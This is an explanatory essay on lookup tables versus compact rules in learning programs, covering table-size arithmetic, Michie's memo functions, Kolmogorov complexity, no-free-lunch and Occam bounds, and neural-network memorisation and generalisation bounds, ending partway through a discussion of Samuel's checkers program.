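# Can a self-improving program replace lookup tables with compact general rules?

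## What does a lookup table cost, and what would count as escaping it?

A lookup table is a stored list of input-output pairs, and a program that uses one answers a question by finding the matching entry. A rule is a procedure of fixed length that computes the output for every input in its domain, including inputs nobody has stored. Most working software uses both, and programmers usually choose between them by weighing speed against memory. When a program has to learn a task by storing answers, it needs more storage and more experience for each new case. Once it has found the rule, it needs no more of either. Whether a program can move from storing answers to computing them on its own also bears on the claim that self-improving software could become much more capable very quickly.

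Addition is a mapping because it assigns one output (the sum) to each possible input (a pair of numbers). Different methods of adding can produce the same mapping. A child who knows by heart that 7 + 6 = 13 but cannot do 17 + 6 has memorised, storing the answers to particular inputs without gaining the ability to answer others. A child who can carry digits generalises, which means answering correctly on inputs that were not among the examples. A self-improving program gets better at its task through its own operation, by learning from results or by changing its code. If such a program gets better at adding, it could be memorising or generalising, and we cannot tell which from its score on sums it has already seen.

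### The size of the table

A complete lookup table stores one output for every possible input. If the input takes n bits and the output m bits, there are 2^n possible inputs, so the table takes m × 2^n bits. (The inputs don't need to be stored, because an entry's position in the table identifies its input.) For the addition of two 32-bit numbers, a common size on computers, n = 64 and m = 33, because the sum can be one bit longer than either number. The table then takes 33 × 2^64 bits, which is about 6 × 10^20 bits, or 76 exabytes (76 billion gigabytes).

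An electronic adder does the same job with roughly 160 logic gates, which are circuits that combine one or two bits into one. It uses the schoolbook method of adding one column at a time. In each column, a small unit takes one bit from each number and the carry from the previous column, then outputs a sum bit and a new carry. Each unit can be built from five gates, so a chain of 32 units uses 160.

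| Width of each number | Complete table, in bits | Gates in the adder |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 590,000 (74 kilobytes) | 40 |
| 16 bits | 7.3 × 10^10 (9 gigabytes) | 80 |
| 32 bits | 6.1 × 10^20 (76 exabytes) | 160 |
| 64 bits | 2.2 × 10^40 | 320 |

Each extra bit of width multiplies the number of rows in the lookup table by four and adds five gates to the circuit. A written program does better than the circuit because an instruction to repeat a step for every column stays the same length however many columns there are.

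The formula does not depend on what the table holds. Designers who work with field-programmable gate arrays, chips that consist largely of tiny lookup tables, run into this constantly. Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) explain in *PixLUT* that one such table reads six bits, stores 64 and can reproduce any function of its six inputs, so its size depends on how many bits it reads, not on what it computes. In their image classifier, a single unit could in principle read 1,152 bits from the layer below, but a table for all of them would have 2^1,152 rows. Each unit therefore reads at most six bits, and a whole stage of training is devoted to choosing which ones.

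In return, the designers gain speed. *PolyLUT* (2025), which describes a related design, notes that reading a table takes the same time however complicated the stored function is, and that a single read can replace a multiplication, a sum and several further steps. The classifier of Soegeng and colleagues takes 59 to 75 nanoseconds to process an image and accepts a new one at every tick of a 200-megahertz clock. This speed comes with lower accuracy. The classifier scored 74.9% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, while an earlier design that kept its arithmetic reached 90.9% on another chip, at about 29 microseconds an image.

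### Filling the table, and the entry that isn't there

Storage is the easiest requirement to calculate, but someone also has to obtain the answers. At a billion sums a second, filling 2^64 entries would take about 585 years, and addition is an easy case because an adder can compute the sums. When nobody knows the rule, each entry requires an observation, an experiment or an hour of an expert's time.

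In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky (2007) tells a parable about a world where nobody understands arithmetic. Pocket calculators there work from a giant table of sums, for numbers up to a hundred, that a team of experts has typed in by hand. If a user enters two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator shows an out-of-range error. The table not only takes work to type in, but also has no answer for any pair the experts left out, even if it has every neighbouring pair.

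How bad this gets depends on how much of the domain the table covers. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, worked out a case. His target was John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese holds a written conversation in it by following a book. In Levesque's version, the man receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum. Book A is a pure lookup table with 10^200 entries, which could not exist even if the universe had the 10^100 atoms Levesque allows it (the usual estimate is nearer 10^80). A partial table hardly helps, because with 10^20 entries, about the most he thought anyone could build at the time, the chance that it includes a random list is 1 in 10^180.

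Book B is a pamphlet containing a 10 × 10 table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures. The first looks up the sum of two digits in the table. The second uses those lookups to add a digit to a three-digit number. The third adds up a column of twenty digits, and the fourth works through the columns from right to left, writing down a digit for each and passing the carry to the next. The man can follow these procedures without ever having heard of addition, but Levesque argues that he is still adding.

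Levesque then considers books with bigger tables. Book D handles digits two at a time and has a 100 × 100 table. Book C handles whole ten-digit numbers and relies on a device with 10^20 stored sums. He accepts both as addition, in base 100 and base 10^10, so table size cannot be what separates Book A from the others. Levesque says the difference is general competence. Book B would need perhaps one more page to handle any list of numbers of any length, while Book A could not do so with any number of extra pages. That seems right, and it is a claim about how much each book would have to grow to cover more cases.

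### Michie's rule part and rote part

A program can also keep both a table and a rule for the same mapping, and use each to help the other. Michie (1968), in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, proposed this as a facility for programming languages, so that computers could improve the efficiency of their own programs while running them. He distinguished a function from both the procedure that evaluates it and the table that lists its values. Every function in a program could therefore have a "rule part" and a "rote part", and the machine could automatically choose which to use each time.

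Michie's colleague Popplestone, who wrote the memo function routines, reproduces Michie's factorial example in his summary *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning* (1998). The factorial of n is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. One line of POP-2, the Edinburgh programming language, attached a rote, or table of stored results, with room for 100 entries to the factorial procedure. When first asked for the factorial of 9, the program multiplies it out and stores the result, along with the smaller factorials it computed on the way. A later request for the factorial of 10 then takes one multiplication. Programmers still use the technique, now called memoisation. It had an early practical use in Freddy, Edinburgh's assembly robot of the early 1970s. According to Michie's *Curriculum Vitae*, the computers that ran Freddy were too slow by orders of magnitude, and memo functions made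 up for the lack of speed.

In all of this, the rule supplies the table's entries. Storing them saves time, but the program still can't answer any question that it could not have answered before. Michie also proposed using the table to change the rule. The rule might modify itself, he wrote, and "seek to increase its agreement with the contents of the rote". The stored answers could come from somewhere other than the rule, and a rule that changed until it reproduced them might go on to answer inputs that nobody had stored. A present-day reader would call this learning from examples, and Popplestone remarks that on this view even data mining is a kind of memoisation. But POP-2 programmers got only the facility for storing results, and Michie's sentence doesn't specify how a rule should change, or which rule to prefer when many agree with the same hundred entries.

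Five years later, Michie wanted the rote to hold something better than single cases. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had convinced him that plain storage and recall could improve performance a lot. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) suggested a dictionary of generalised descriptions, such as classes of game positions that are strategically alike. The program would consult it by recognising the type of situation instead of matching it point by point. He noted that such a dictionary, with an action listed for each type, is formally equivalent to a computer program.

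The mixed design has since returned on a much larger scale. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a module called Engram, which looks up short runs of text in a table while the rest of the network computes. Even after they merged variants such as capitalised forms, their vocabulary allowed about 10^15 different runs of three tokens (words or pieces of words). That is too many for a complete table, so they let different runs share slots. They fixed the total number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the computation spent on each token, and varied how much of the spare capacity went to the table. The best share was 20 to 25%. With no table, the network used its early layers to reconstruct stock phrases. When the table took nearly all of the spare capacity, the network lost the capacity to deal with context.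 The best split gave a modest gain, reducing prediction error from 1.7248 to 1.7109 at the larger of the two scales they tried.

### Ruling out a table from the outside

An outsider cannot tell from a program's correct answers alone whether it is using a table or a rule, because a table can imitate any rule on any finite set of questions. But *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that also knowing the program's length is enough to exclude a table in many cases.

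The post counts a program as a lookup table if it stores some representation of each input and each output and searches the list for a match. The program may compress the entries, provided that each one stays identifiable. Say the table has M cells, half of them for inputs and half for outputs, and that these contain N different strings. String number i turns up cᵢ times, so the cᵢ add up to M. If string i gets a codeword of lᵢ bits, the table takes

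L = Σ cᵢ lᵢ bits,

and the question is how small L can be.

The codewords cannot all be short. For a run of bits to split into codewords in only one way, the codeword lengths lᵢ must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. Each codeword can be pictured as using up a share of the possible bit patterns. A one-bit codeword uses half, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and so on. The most compact code uses all of them, so the sum equals 1.

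Minimising L under this constraint is a standard exercise with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which yields cᵢ = λ ln 2 × 2^(−lᵢ) for every i. Adding these equations up gives M on the left and λ ln 2 on the right. Hence cᵢ = M × 2^(−lᵢ), and

lᵢ = log₂(M/cᵢ),

so that common strings get short codewords and a string that occurs once gets log₂ M bits. Putting the lengths back into L gives

L_min = Σ cᵢ log₂(M/cᵢ) = M × H,

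where H is the entropy of the entries, the average number of bits it takes to identify one of them. The code that does the encoding, decoding and searching comes on top, so M × H is a floor.

The post's example is a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it receives. If the tester chooses inputs so that no string occurs twice, every cᵢ is 1 and the floor is M log₂ M. This floor reaches a million bits at about 63,000 cells, or 31,500 inputs and their outputs. A program of this length that answers more than about 31,500 such questions correctly is not a lookup table.

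A program that passes the test may still not be computing the intended function, because another function could give the same answers on every input the tester tried. The floor also depends on how a lookup table is defined. A table that identifies entries by position, like the 76-exabyte one for addition, stores no inputs, so it could need only half the cells if the tester went through the inputs in a predictable order. Requiring 63,000 correct answers instead of 31,500 would cover that possibility. According to the post, tables take little space when many inputs share an output, so a tester should pick questions with varied answers. The post adds that if only a few inputs matter, the table may well be the shorter program.

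AdderBoard, a contest maintained by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, provides a real test case for addition. It seeks the smallest transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. Entries must be at least 99% accurate on 10,000 pairs not used in training. A complete table would have 10^20 entries. The smallest hand-built transformer in the contest has 10 parameters. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained a transformer with 57 parameters, starting from random values, and it got all 10,010 test sums right. By the formula above, a table of those sums alone would take at least 286,000 bits, if no pair or total repeats. The 57 parameters, at 32 bits each, take about 1,800. The code that runs the network is longer than that, and its designer built a fair amount of knowledge about digits and columns into it, but it contains no list of sums.

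### Is there a line between a table and a rule?

Readers of the post objected that it draws a line across a continuum. One raised the examples of a program that can only check answers, so it tries every candidate until one passes, and a program that divides its input by some number N and looks up the remainder. Another argued that, for practical purposes, computing a function is a very good way of compressing its table.

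The author granted that hybrids exist but kept the distinction between tables and computation. In a table, even a compressed one, each input has an identifiable row. Taking a remainder merges many inputs into one, so no input has its own row, and the program has captured something about the function. Suppose the function squares the last digit of a whole number. A program could divide by ten, take the remainder to get the last digit, and look up its square in a table of ten rows. The program has a fixed length and is right for every whole number, so by the author's standard it computes the function, even though it contains a table.

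In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, the author replied to the point about compression that a finite table gives correct answers for a finite number of inputs. If the possible inputs outnumber the rows, the table and the rule differ on at least one input. The author conceded that little distinction remains when a table can hold every input, but thought most interesting cases were not like that, since the sentences anyone could type into a language model far outnumber what the model could store. A third reader noticed that the failure need not be visible, because a program can scramble its index so that every input lands on some row and every question returns something. The author accepted this, and also agreed with the remark that almost all real programs mix computation with lookup.

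The objectors seem to be right about a single program with a fixed set of inputs. It matters little whether Book D, with its ten thousand stored sums, is a rule with a big table or a table with a clever index. The distinction matters when the set of inputs can grow. An observer can then measure both the program's total length, including stored data, and the set of inputs it answers correctly. A table gets longer with every new batch of inputs it covers. A program has escaped the lookup table when its length stops growing while the set of inputs it answers correctly keeps growing.

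Mixed programs can pass this test. The last-digit program passes with its ten rows, and Book B passes with its hundred once it has its extra page. The program with the scrambled index fails because the number of sums it gets right stays constant along with its length. Running time and working memory do not count, since longer sums take more of both under any method. The program's length cannot settle below that of the shortest program for the mapping, which is the mapping's Kolmogorov complexity. Michie's factorial also passes, but a programmer supplied its rule. A self-improving program's length must level off through the program's own operation, so that one that works up from 8-bit to 64-bit sums ends up no longer than it was at some earlier stage.

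## When does a short rule exist, and why would it hold for unseen inputs?

A learning program's length can level off only if the mapping has a short rule. Counting shows that most mappings have none. A function that reads n bits and outputs yes or no has a table of 2^n bits, and each way of filling in the table gives a different function, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. There are 256 for three bits, about four billion for five bits, and for 20 bits the number has about 316,000 digits.

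Short descriptions are much scarcer. Suppose we want to describe a function in at least c fewer bits than its table, using a formula, a circuit, a program or any other method. Each function needs its own description. If every description marks its own end, the Kraft–McMillan inequality applies again, and at most 2^(N − c) descriptions can have N − c bits or fewer, where N is the length of the table in bits. There are 2^N functions, so at most one in 2^c can have such a description. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives this result for bit strings of any kind. Fewer than one function in a thousand therefore has a description ten bits shorter than its table, and fewer than one in a million has one 20 bits shorter. Even a 20-bit saving is negligible for a function of 20 bits, whose table has 1,048,576 bits.

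Claude Shannon counted circuits in the same way in 1949. Each gate takes its inputs from two other places in the circuit, and naming two out of s gates takes about 2 log₂ s bits. Renumbering the gates doesn't change the circuit, which saves roughly log₂ s bits per gate. Describing a circuit of s gates therefore takes about s log₂ s bits. Such circuits can cover most yes-or-no functions of n bits only when s log₂ s reaches 2^n, which happens at about 2^n/n gates. For 20 input bits, most functions need around 52,000 gates. For 64 input bits, most need around 3 × 10^17 gates to compute a single output, while the 32-bit adder, which also reads 64 bits, can be built with 160.

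### What the examples leave open

A learner also sees only part of the table. Suppose it has seen m of the 2^n answers of a yes-or-no function. The remaining answers could be anything, so 2^(2^n − m) functions still fit, and exactly half of them output yes at any unseen input.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) works through a case with 19 inputs and 19 possible outputs, both numbered 0 to 18. A learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would guess that f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. However, the remainder after dividing x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 by 19 also fits all three observations, and it gives f(0) = 9.

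The cubic belongs to both a large family of functions and a small one, so we can't reject it on the grounds that it comes from a big family and big families can fit anything. There are 130,321 cubics of this kind and only 361 straight lines, but only 361 of the cubics, including this one, begin x³ − 4x². That smaller family looks contrived to us because we already favour straight lines. If the true function is the cubic, a learner that considers only the contrived family will do well, and one that considers only straight lines will do badly.

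David Wolpert showed in 1996 that if every yes-or-no problem counts equally, every learner gets an average of 50% of unseen inputs right. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. To beat chance on some problems, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the examples equally well. The same bias lowers its accuracy on other problems.

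Ebtekar and colleagues argue that choosing a bias from past problems, such as favouring straight lines because they have worked before, is itself a learning problem. If we treat each whole function from the past as a single example, the same count shows that these examples don't favour any possible next function over another. In their toy model of evolution, each creature in an infinite population is born with one fixed function. Every day brings one input, and only the creatures that answer it correctly survive. After three days, all the survivors are right about 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with every function in equal numbers, just one survivor in 19 will get through the fourth day, the rate expected from random guessing. Selection can produce creatures that generalise only if the starting population already contained more of some functions than of others. Similarly, a program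 that rewrites its own learning method must get its first bias from somewhere other than its data.

### Real data are not typical

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept the no free lunch theorems but doubt that they matter much in practice. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a fixed programming language. A few lines of code can print the complete table for adding 32-bit numbers, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. A typical table of that size has a Kolmogorov complexity close to its length. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other.

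Wolpert's average gives every possible labelling of the data equal weight, and by the counting argument almost all of these labellings are incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested whether real labels are incompressible too, using trained classifiers as compressors. A classifier assigns a probability to each label, and a suitable code can store the correct label in log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave it. A label given a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one given 99% takes about a seventieth of a bit. The total must also include the compressed size of the classifier and of the decompression program.

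Even with these included, the labels of CIFAR-10 took well below the 3.3 bits each that a plain list of ten classes requires. The labels of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and of most of the spreadsheet-like datasets they tried also took far fewer bits than a plain list would. Since a random labelling has less than one chance in 2^c of shrinking by c bits, they could rule out with extreme confidence that these labels were drawn at random.

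Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether learners also prefer short descriptions. They rearranged records of advertising clicks and airline delays into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned compressible rules, although neighbouring "pixels" were unrelated. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially higher probabilities to number sequences that came from short formulas, and even untrained language models with random parameters favoured simple continuations. They conclude that one learner with a general preference for short descriptions can do well in many fields. This is an observation about the datasets people collect, and it has exceptions. For example, no short rule gives people's telephone numbers from their names.

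A rule's length depends on the language used to write it. Switching languages can change lengths by up to a constant, and when the rules are small, that constant can outweigh the difference between them. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference can pass for a preference for simplicity if we pick a language that gives the favoured functions short names. They suggest measuring length relative to everything the learner already has access to, which they call an information vantage point. For example, "Text of *Hamlet*" completely describes the play for a reader who knows where to find a copy, but a reader without a copy would need the full text.

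Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, is an idealised method that predicts with a mixture of all possible programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Another predictor can provably beat it only to the extent that the predictor's code already contains information about the data. This is a good reason to prefer short programs over other starting points, although no computer can carry out the full method.

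### How many examples a short rule needs

A preference for short rules is of little use unless short rules that fit the examples also hold for unseen inputs. Blumer and colleagues gave a reason to expect that they do in *Occam's razor* (1987), showing that a program can learn efficiently whenever it can efficiently find a nearly shortest rule that fits its observations.

The bound behind this takes a few lines to derive. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that a bad rule gets one randomly chosen example right is less than 1 − ε. For m independent examples, the chance that it gets them all right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). There are at most 2^b rules of b bits, so the chance that even one bad rule fits every example is below 2^b × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for m gives

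m = (1/ε)(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

With this many examples, a b-bit rule that fits them all has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.01, a 1,000-bit rule needs about 70,000 examples, whether it has a thousand possible inputs or 10^20. A table for a yes-or-no function of 20 bits counts as a rule of 1,048,576 bits, so by the same formula it would need about 73 million examples. Only about a million inputs exist, so the bound gives no guarantee for an incomplete table.

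We have to count the bits in a language chosen before seeing the examples. Otherwise we could invent a language in which the cubic with the remainders is one bit long. The examples and the later inputs must also come from the same source. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* therefore describes the theorem as a formal justification of the principle, "albeit in a restricted setting". If a program is supposed to work up from 8-bit to 64-bit sums but all its examples are 8-bit sums, the bound covers only further 8-bit sums.

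The length of a rule can also be measured in more than one way. In *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, Li, Tromp and Vitányi replaced the written length with a form of Kolmogorov complexity and got a better bound in several cases. One case is DNA sequencing, which reconstructs a string of about three billion letters from fragments of about 500. The standard method repeatedly joins the two fragments that overlap most, and may produce a string twice as long as it should be. Written out, that string is very long, but given the true sequence, a few pointers into it are enough to specify the reconstruction. Counting only those pointers cuts the required number of fragments by a factor of about seven.

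Conversely, Li and colleagues also prove that for many kinds of rule, a program that can learn can compress. The program learns a rule that is right on most of its examples and then attaches a list of the ones the rule gets wrong. Together, the rule and the list reproduce every answer, and for a large sample they take up less space than the answers. This is Michie's pairing of a rule part with a rote part, with the rote part holding only the exceptions.

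### Finding the rule, and running it

The bound counts examples but not the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. No program can always find the shortest such rule, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. If a program could, we could use it to write a short program that goes through all bit strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But this short program would be a description of that string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The practical obstacle is that some candidate programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell them from programs that are merely slow.

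A learner can still put an upper limit on a rule's length, since any working code for the rule provides one. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bases its guarantees for models that grade text on such a limit, the compressed size of the changes that training made to a fixed base model. The base model's own size is not counted because the model existed before the examples.

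Finding a rule can be infeasible even when we know that a very short one exists. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string of bits. By Finzi and colleagues' definition, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (growing no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length) can tell the output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such algorithm can predict the next bit from the earlier ones much better than chance. They call the existence of such generators a conjecture, though modern cryptography depends on it. Cryptographers can use a generator to build a pseudorandom function, which combines a secret key with any input to give an output that looks random.

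Suppose a learner knows everything about such a function except its 128-bit key. By the Occam bound with b = 128, about 9,300 examples are enough to single out a key that is right 99% of the time. But trying all 3.4 × 10^38 keys at a billion billion a second would take about ten trillion years. If the conjecture is right, no other method is fast enough either, so the function would look like a table with no pattern to any learner we could build, even though its rule fits on a page.

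There are also mappings for which we know a short rule that would take too long to run. The rules of chess take up a few pages, and a program could always find a best move by following every line of play to its end. Shannon estimated in 1950 that, at a million lines a second, this would take more than 10^90 years for the first move. He also considered a dictionary with a move for every position, which would need about 10^43 entries. In the 1970s Michie worked on a "theory of advice" for programs between these extremes. Advice is stored information that a program could in principle work out for itself, but not in the time it has. For instance, a chess program might store patterns that settle an endgame instead of searching through it each time. A program that stores some information is therefore often more useful than the shortest one.

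Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity adds the base-two logarithm of a program's running time to its length. By this measure, an extra stored bit is worth having if it more than halves the running time. Advice of a fixed size doesn't turn a rule back into a lookup table, because the program's length still levels off as it covers more inputs, though at a higher figure than it would without the advice.

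### Choosing between rules by length

The Occam bound, as stated above, requires a rule that fits every example, but real rules usually have exceptions. The minimum description length principle allows exceptions and counts the length of their description. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a two-part code, whose total length is the length of the rule plus the length of the data once the rule is known. The best rule gives the smallest total.

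Suppose someone has recorded 1,000 yes-or-no answers in order, so a plain table of them takes 1,000 bits. A 50-bit rule gets 95% of them right. We can correct the other 50 by listing their positions, which takes ten bits each because 2^10 is just over 1,000. The total is 50 + 500 = 550 bits. A 150-bit rule gets 99% right and needs ten corrections, for a total of 150 + 100 = 250 bits. This is the shortest option, since a third rule that gets every answer right takes 300 bits. The table below repeats the calculation with fewer and with more answers, ignoring the few bits needed to state how many corrections there are.

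| Description | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50-bit rule, wrong on 5% | 85 | 550 | 7,050 |
| 150-bit rule, wrong on 1% | 157 | 250 | 1,550 |
| 300-bit rule, never wrong | 300 | 300 | 300 |

With 100 answers, the crudest rule is the best description, with the plain table a close second. The perfect rule's 300 bits are justified only when there are many answers to explain. A learner that follows this principle will start with rough rules and move to more complicated ones as it sees more data. Marty and colleagues predict that neural networks will do the same. A network with little data may rely on a shortcut, such as recognising an animal by the background of the photograph, and drop it when enough pictures contradict it. Marty and colleagues also predict that more data can lead to a worse rule, by making it worthwhile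 to learn a complicated cue that happens to work in the training set but is unreliable elsewhere.

### Networks that can learn noise

By the mid-2010s, neural networks seemed to be an exception to this kind of accounting, because they had far more parameters than training examples and still did well on new inputs. The usual explanation was that their design or training kept them from fitting arbitrary data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by replacing the correct labels of a training set with random ones and leaving everything else the same.

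One of their networks, a small version of Inception, had 1.65 million parameters. When trained on the 50,000 correctly labelled training images of CIFAR-10, it classified all of them correctly, along with 85.75% of the test images. When trained on random labels, it still matched every training label but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would score with ten classes. Training on random labels took only a little longer. A larger network reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels on ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. Networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

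Fifty thousand random labels, each one of ten, contain about 166,000 bits, and no rule can shorten them. The network must have stored them, so it acted as a lookup table in this experiment. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted all of them, but its test error rose steadily with the amount of noise. They infer that it learned the remaining pattern and memorised the rest.

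They also tried switching off the standard techniques meant to discourage memorising, such as a penalty on large parameters or random cropping of the training images. The small Inception network's test accuracy fell from 89.05% to 85.75%. The network still generalised without these techniques, so they could not be the main explanation.

This was a problem for the theory because the older guarantees depend on how many different rules a learner could have produced, and a learner that can fit any labels gets no guarantee. The Occam bound is no more useful if we count every parameter. At 32 bits each, 1.65 million parameters take 53 million bits, and the bound then requires 3.7 billion examples, but the network had only 50,000.

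### Counting the rule instead of the network

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that 53 million bits is the wrong number to put in. What matters is the length of the rule the network found, and a different form of the Occam bound makes this explicit. It begins by giving every possible rule a share of the total probability, with short rules getting more. If a rule's share is 2^(−b), where b is its length in bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ

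error on new inputs ≤ error on the examples + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The formula does not include the number of other rules the learner might have chosen. For a 1,000-bit rule and 70,000 examples, the last term is about seven percentage points. This is weaker than the 1% from the earlier formula because it also allows for rules that get some examples wrong.

This form of the bound gives sensible results for the random-label experiment. A network that has fitted the random labels of CIFAR-10 cannot have a description much shorter than 166,000 bits. With b = 166,000 and m = 50,000, the last term comes to 107%, so the bound guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. A network fitted to the true labels may compress to far fewer bits. Wilson cites a 2022 result that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

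Wilson says the networks have a soft inductive bias, a preference among rules that excludes none of them. His example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the straight line is the fit with the lowest penalty, since higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data curve, the polynomial uses the higher terms. If the data are pure noise, it can still pass through every point. In his tests on three problems, a penalised polynomial with powers up to x^15 did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same order, at every size of training set. The behaviour that seemed strange in networks therefore also occurs in simple polynomial models.

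A low parameter count can also mislead, because the digits of a single number can hold an entire lookup table. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, mention the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter, α. On a suitable set of points, however large, one can choose α with enough digits to make the curve positive or negative at each point as desired.

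Using Wilson's bound on a real network requires compressing the network. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this approach to Arora and colleagues in 2018 and Zhou and colleagues in 2019, who argued that a network should generalise well if it can be shrunk without harming its performance. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first non-vacuous guarantees for language models, with up to about 800 million parameters. A guarantee is non-vacuous if the guaranteed error is lower than guessing would give. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) pointed out that these early guarantees held only for heavily compressed models that produced ungrammatical text. It extended the guarantees to models of 70 billion parameters, partly by counting each token of the training text as a data point instead of each document.

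Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, get much shorter descriptions of models by recording how a model was trained instead of compressing its final parameters. They train two networks side by side, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns from real data. At each step, the student generates many candidate batches of training text from a shared random seed, the teacher selects one, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the seed and the list of selections can repeat the process and get exactly the same student, so the list fully describes it. A selection takes more bits the more the two networks' predictions differ.

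By this method, language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, can be described in about one bit per parameter, or a twentieth of a bit per token of training text. Larger models need fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same accuracy, despite having more parameters, and the guarantees get tighter as models grow. Qiu and colleagues also trained one model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The guarantee was best after about one pass. After that, the description grew faster than the training error fell, as expected if the model was starting to memorise. The method measures a description's length but doesn't produce a usable file, because encoding the selections can take impossibly long. And a billion bits for a model with a billion parameters is short only compared with the data, and still leaves room for a great many facts that follow no rule.

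Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that any of this explains why networks generalise. The classical theorems concern the size of a family of rules, and they hold equally well for a small family of complicated rules. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the rule the network found, but that simplicity depends on the choice of language, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links it to success on new inputs. In their view, bounds like Wilson's do not provide that link, because such a bound is tight only if rules that fit the data happen to be short in the language chosen beforehand. They regard this condition as an assumption about the world, which the name "Occam's razor" wrongly presents as a principle of method.

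They consider several defences of the assumption. One could declare that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to believe. More promisingly, people may make their data simple by how they measure, sort and label things. Or the assumption may hold in some fields and fail in others, and need a separate defence in each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, likewise finds that no single classical framework fully explains the success of deep networks.

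The criticism seems correct about explanation, but it does not affect the guarantees. If a program has fixed its language in advance, found a 1,000-bit rule and checked it on 70,000 examples, the bound holds even if no one can explain why such a short rule exists. A self-improving program could therefore use description length to judge its own progress, at least for inputs like those it has already seen. However, the bound does not provide a way to find good candidate rules, and the program cannot try all 2^1,000 rules of 1,000 bits.

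## Can grouping similar inputs replace the table?

A program that cannot search through every short rule can still try to shrink its table by using one entry for many inputs. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a checkers program that learned in two ways. One version stored positions, and the other adjusted a formula that scored them. Both ran on the same machine, so we can compare them fairly directly.

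The program in Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) usually looked at least three moves ahead. It scored the positions it reached by adding up features such as piece advantage and mobility, then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. The resulting score for the current position was based on more information than one computed from that position alone.

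### 53,000 checkers positions

The first version, which Samuel called rote learning, saved each position that came up in a game along with its worked-back score. If a later search met the same position three moves ahead, the stored score covered three more moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It saved this deeper score for later games to build on. As with Michie's memo functions, the table held only what the program had computed, but in Samuel's program the stored results also improved the play.

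Samuel's program swapped the colours whenever it was White's turn, so every stored position had Black to move, which nearly halved the number of entries. It could also reflect positions that contained only kings about the board's diagonals, merging up to four of them into one. Each entry had an age, which rose by one about every 20 moves and halved whenever the program used the entry. The program deleted entries that grew too old.

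Eventually the memory tape held just over 53,000 positions. The program had learned to open very well and to recognise most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its midgame had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He estimated from how often the program used its stored positions that it would need at least 20 times as many to improve its midgame significantly. These would fill about four million machine words, at an average of 3.8 words per position, and he thought rote learning was practical on the IBM 704 only up to about one million. Collecting the positions would also have taken far too much play.

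Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, according to the University of Alberta. Samuel's tape held roughly one in 10^16 of them. It helped in the opening and the ending, presumably because games start from the same position and often come down to the same few pieces. In the middle of the game, most positions are new, so a table that needs an exact match can't help with them.

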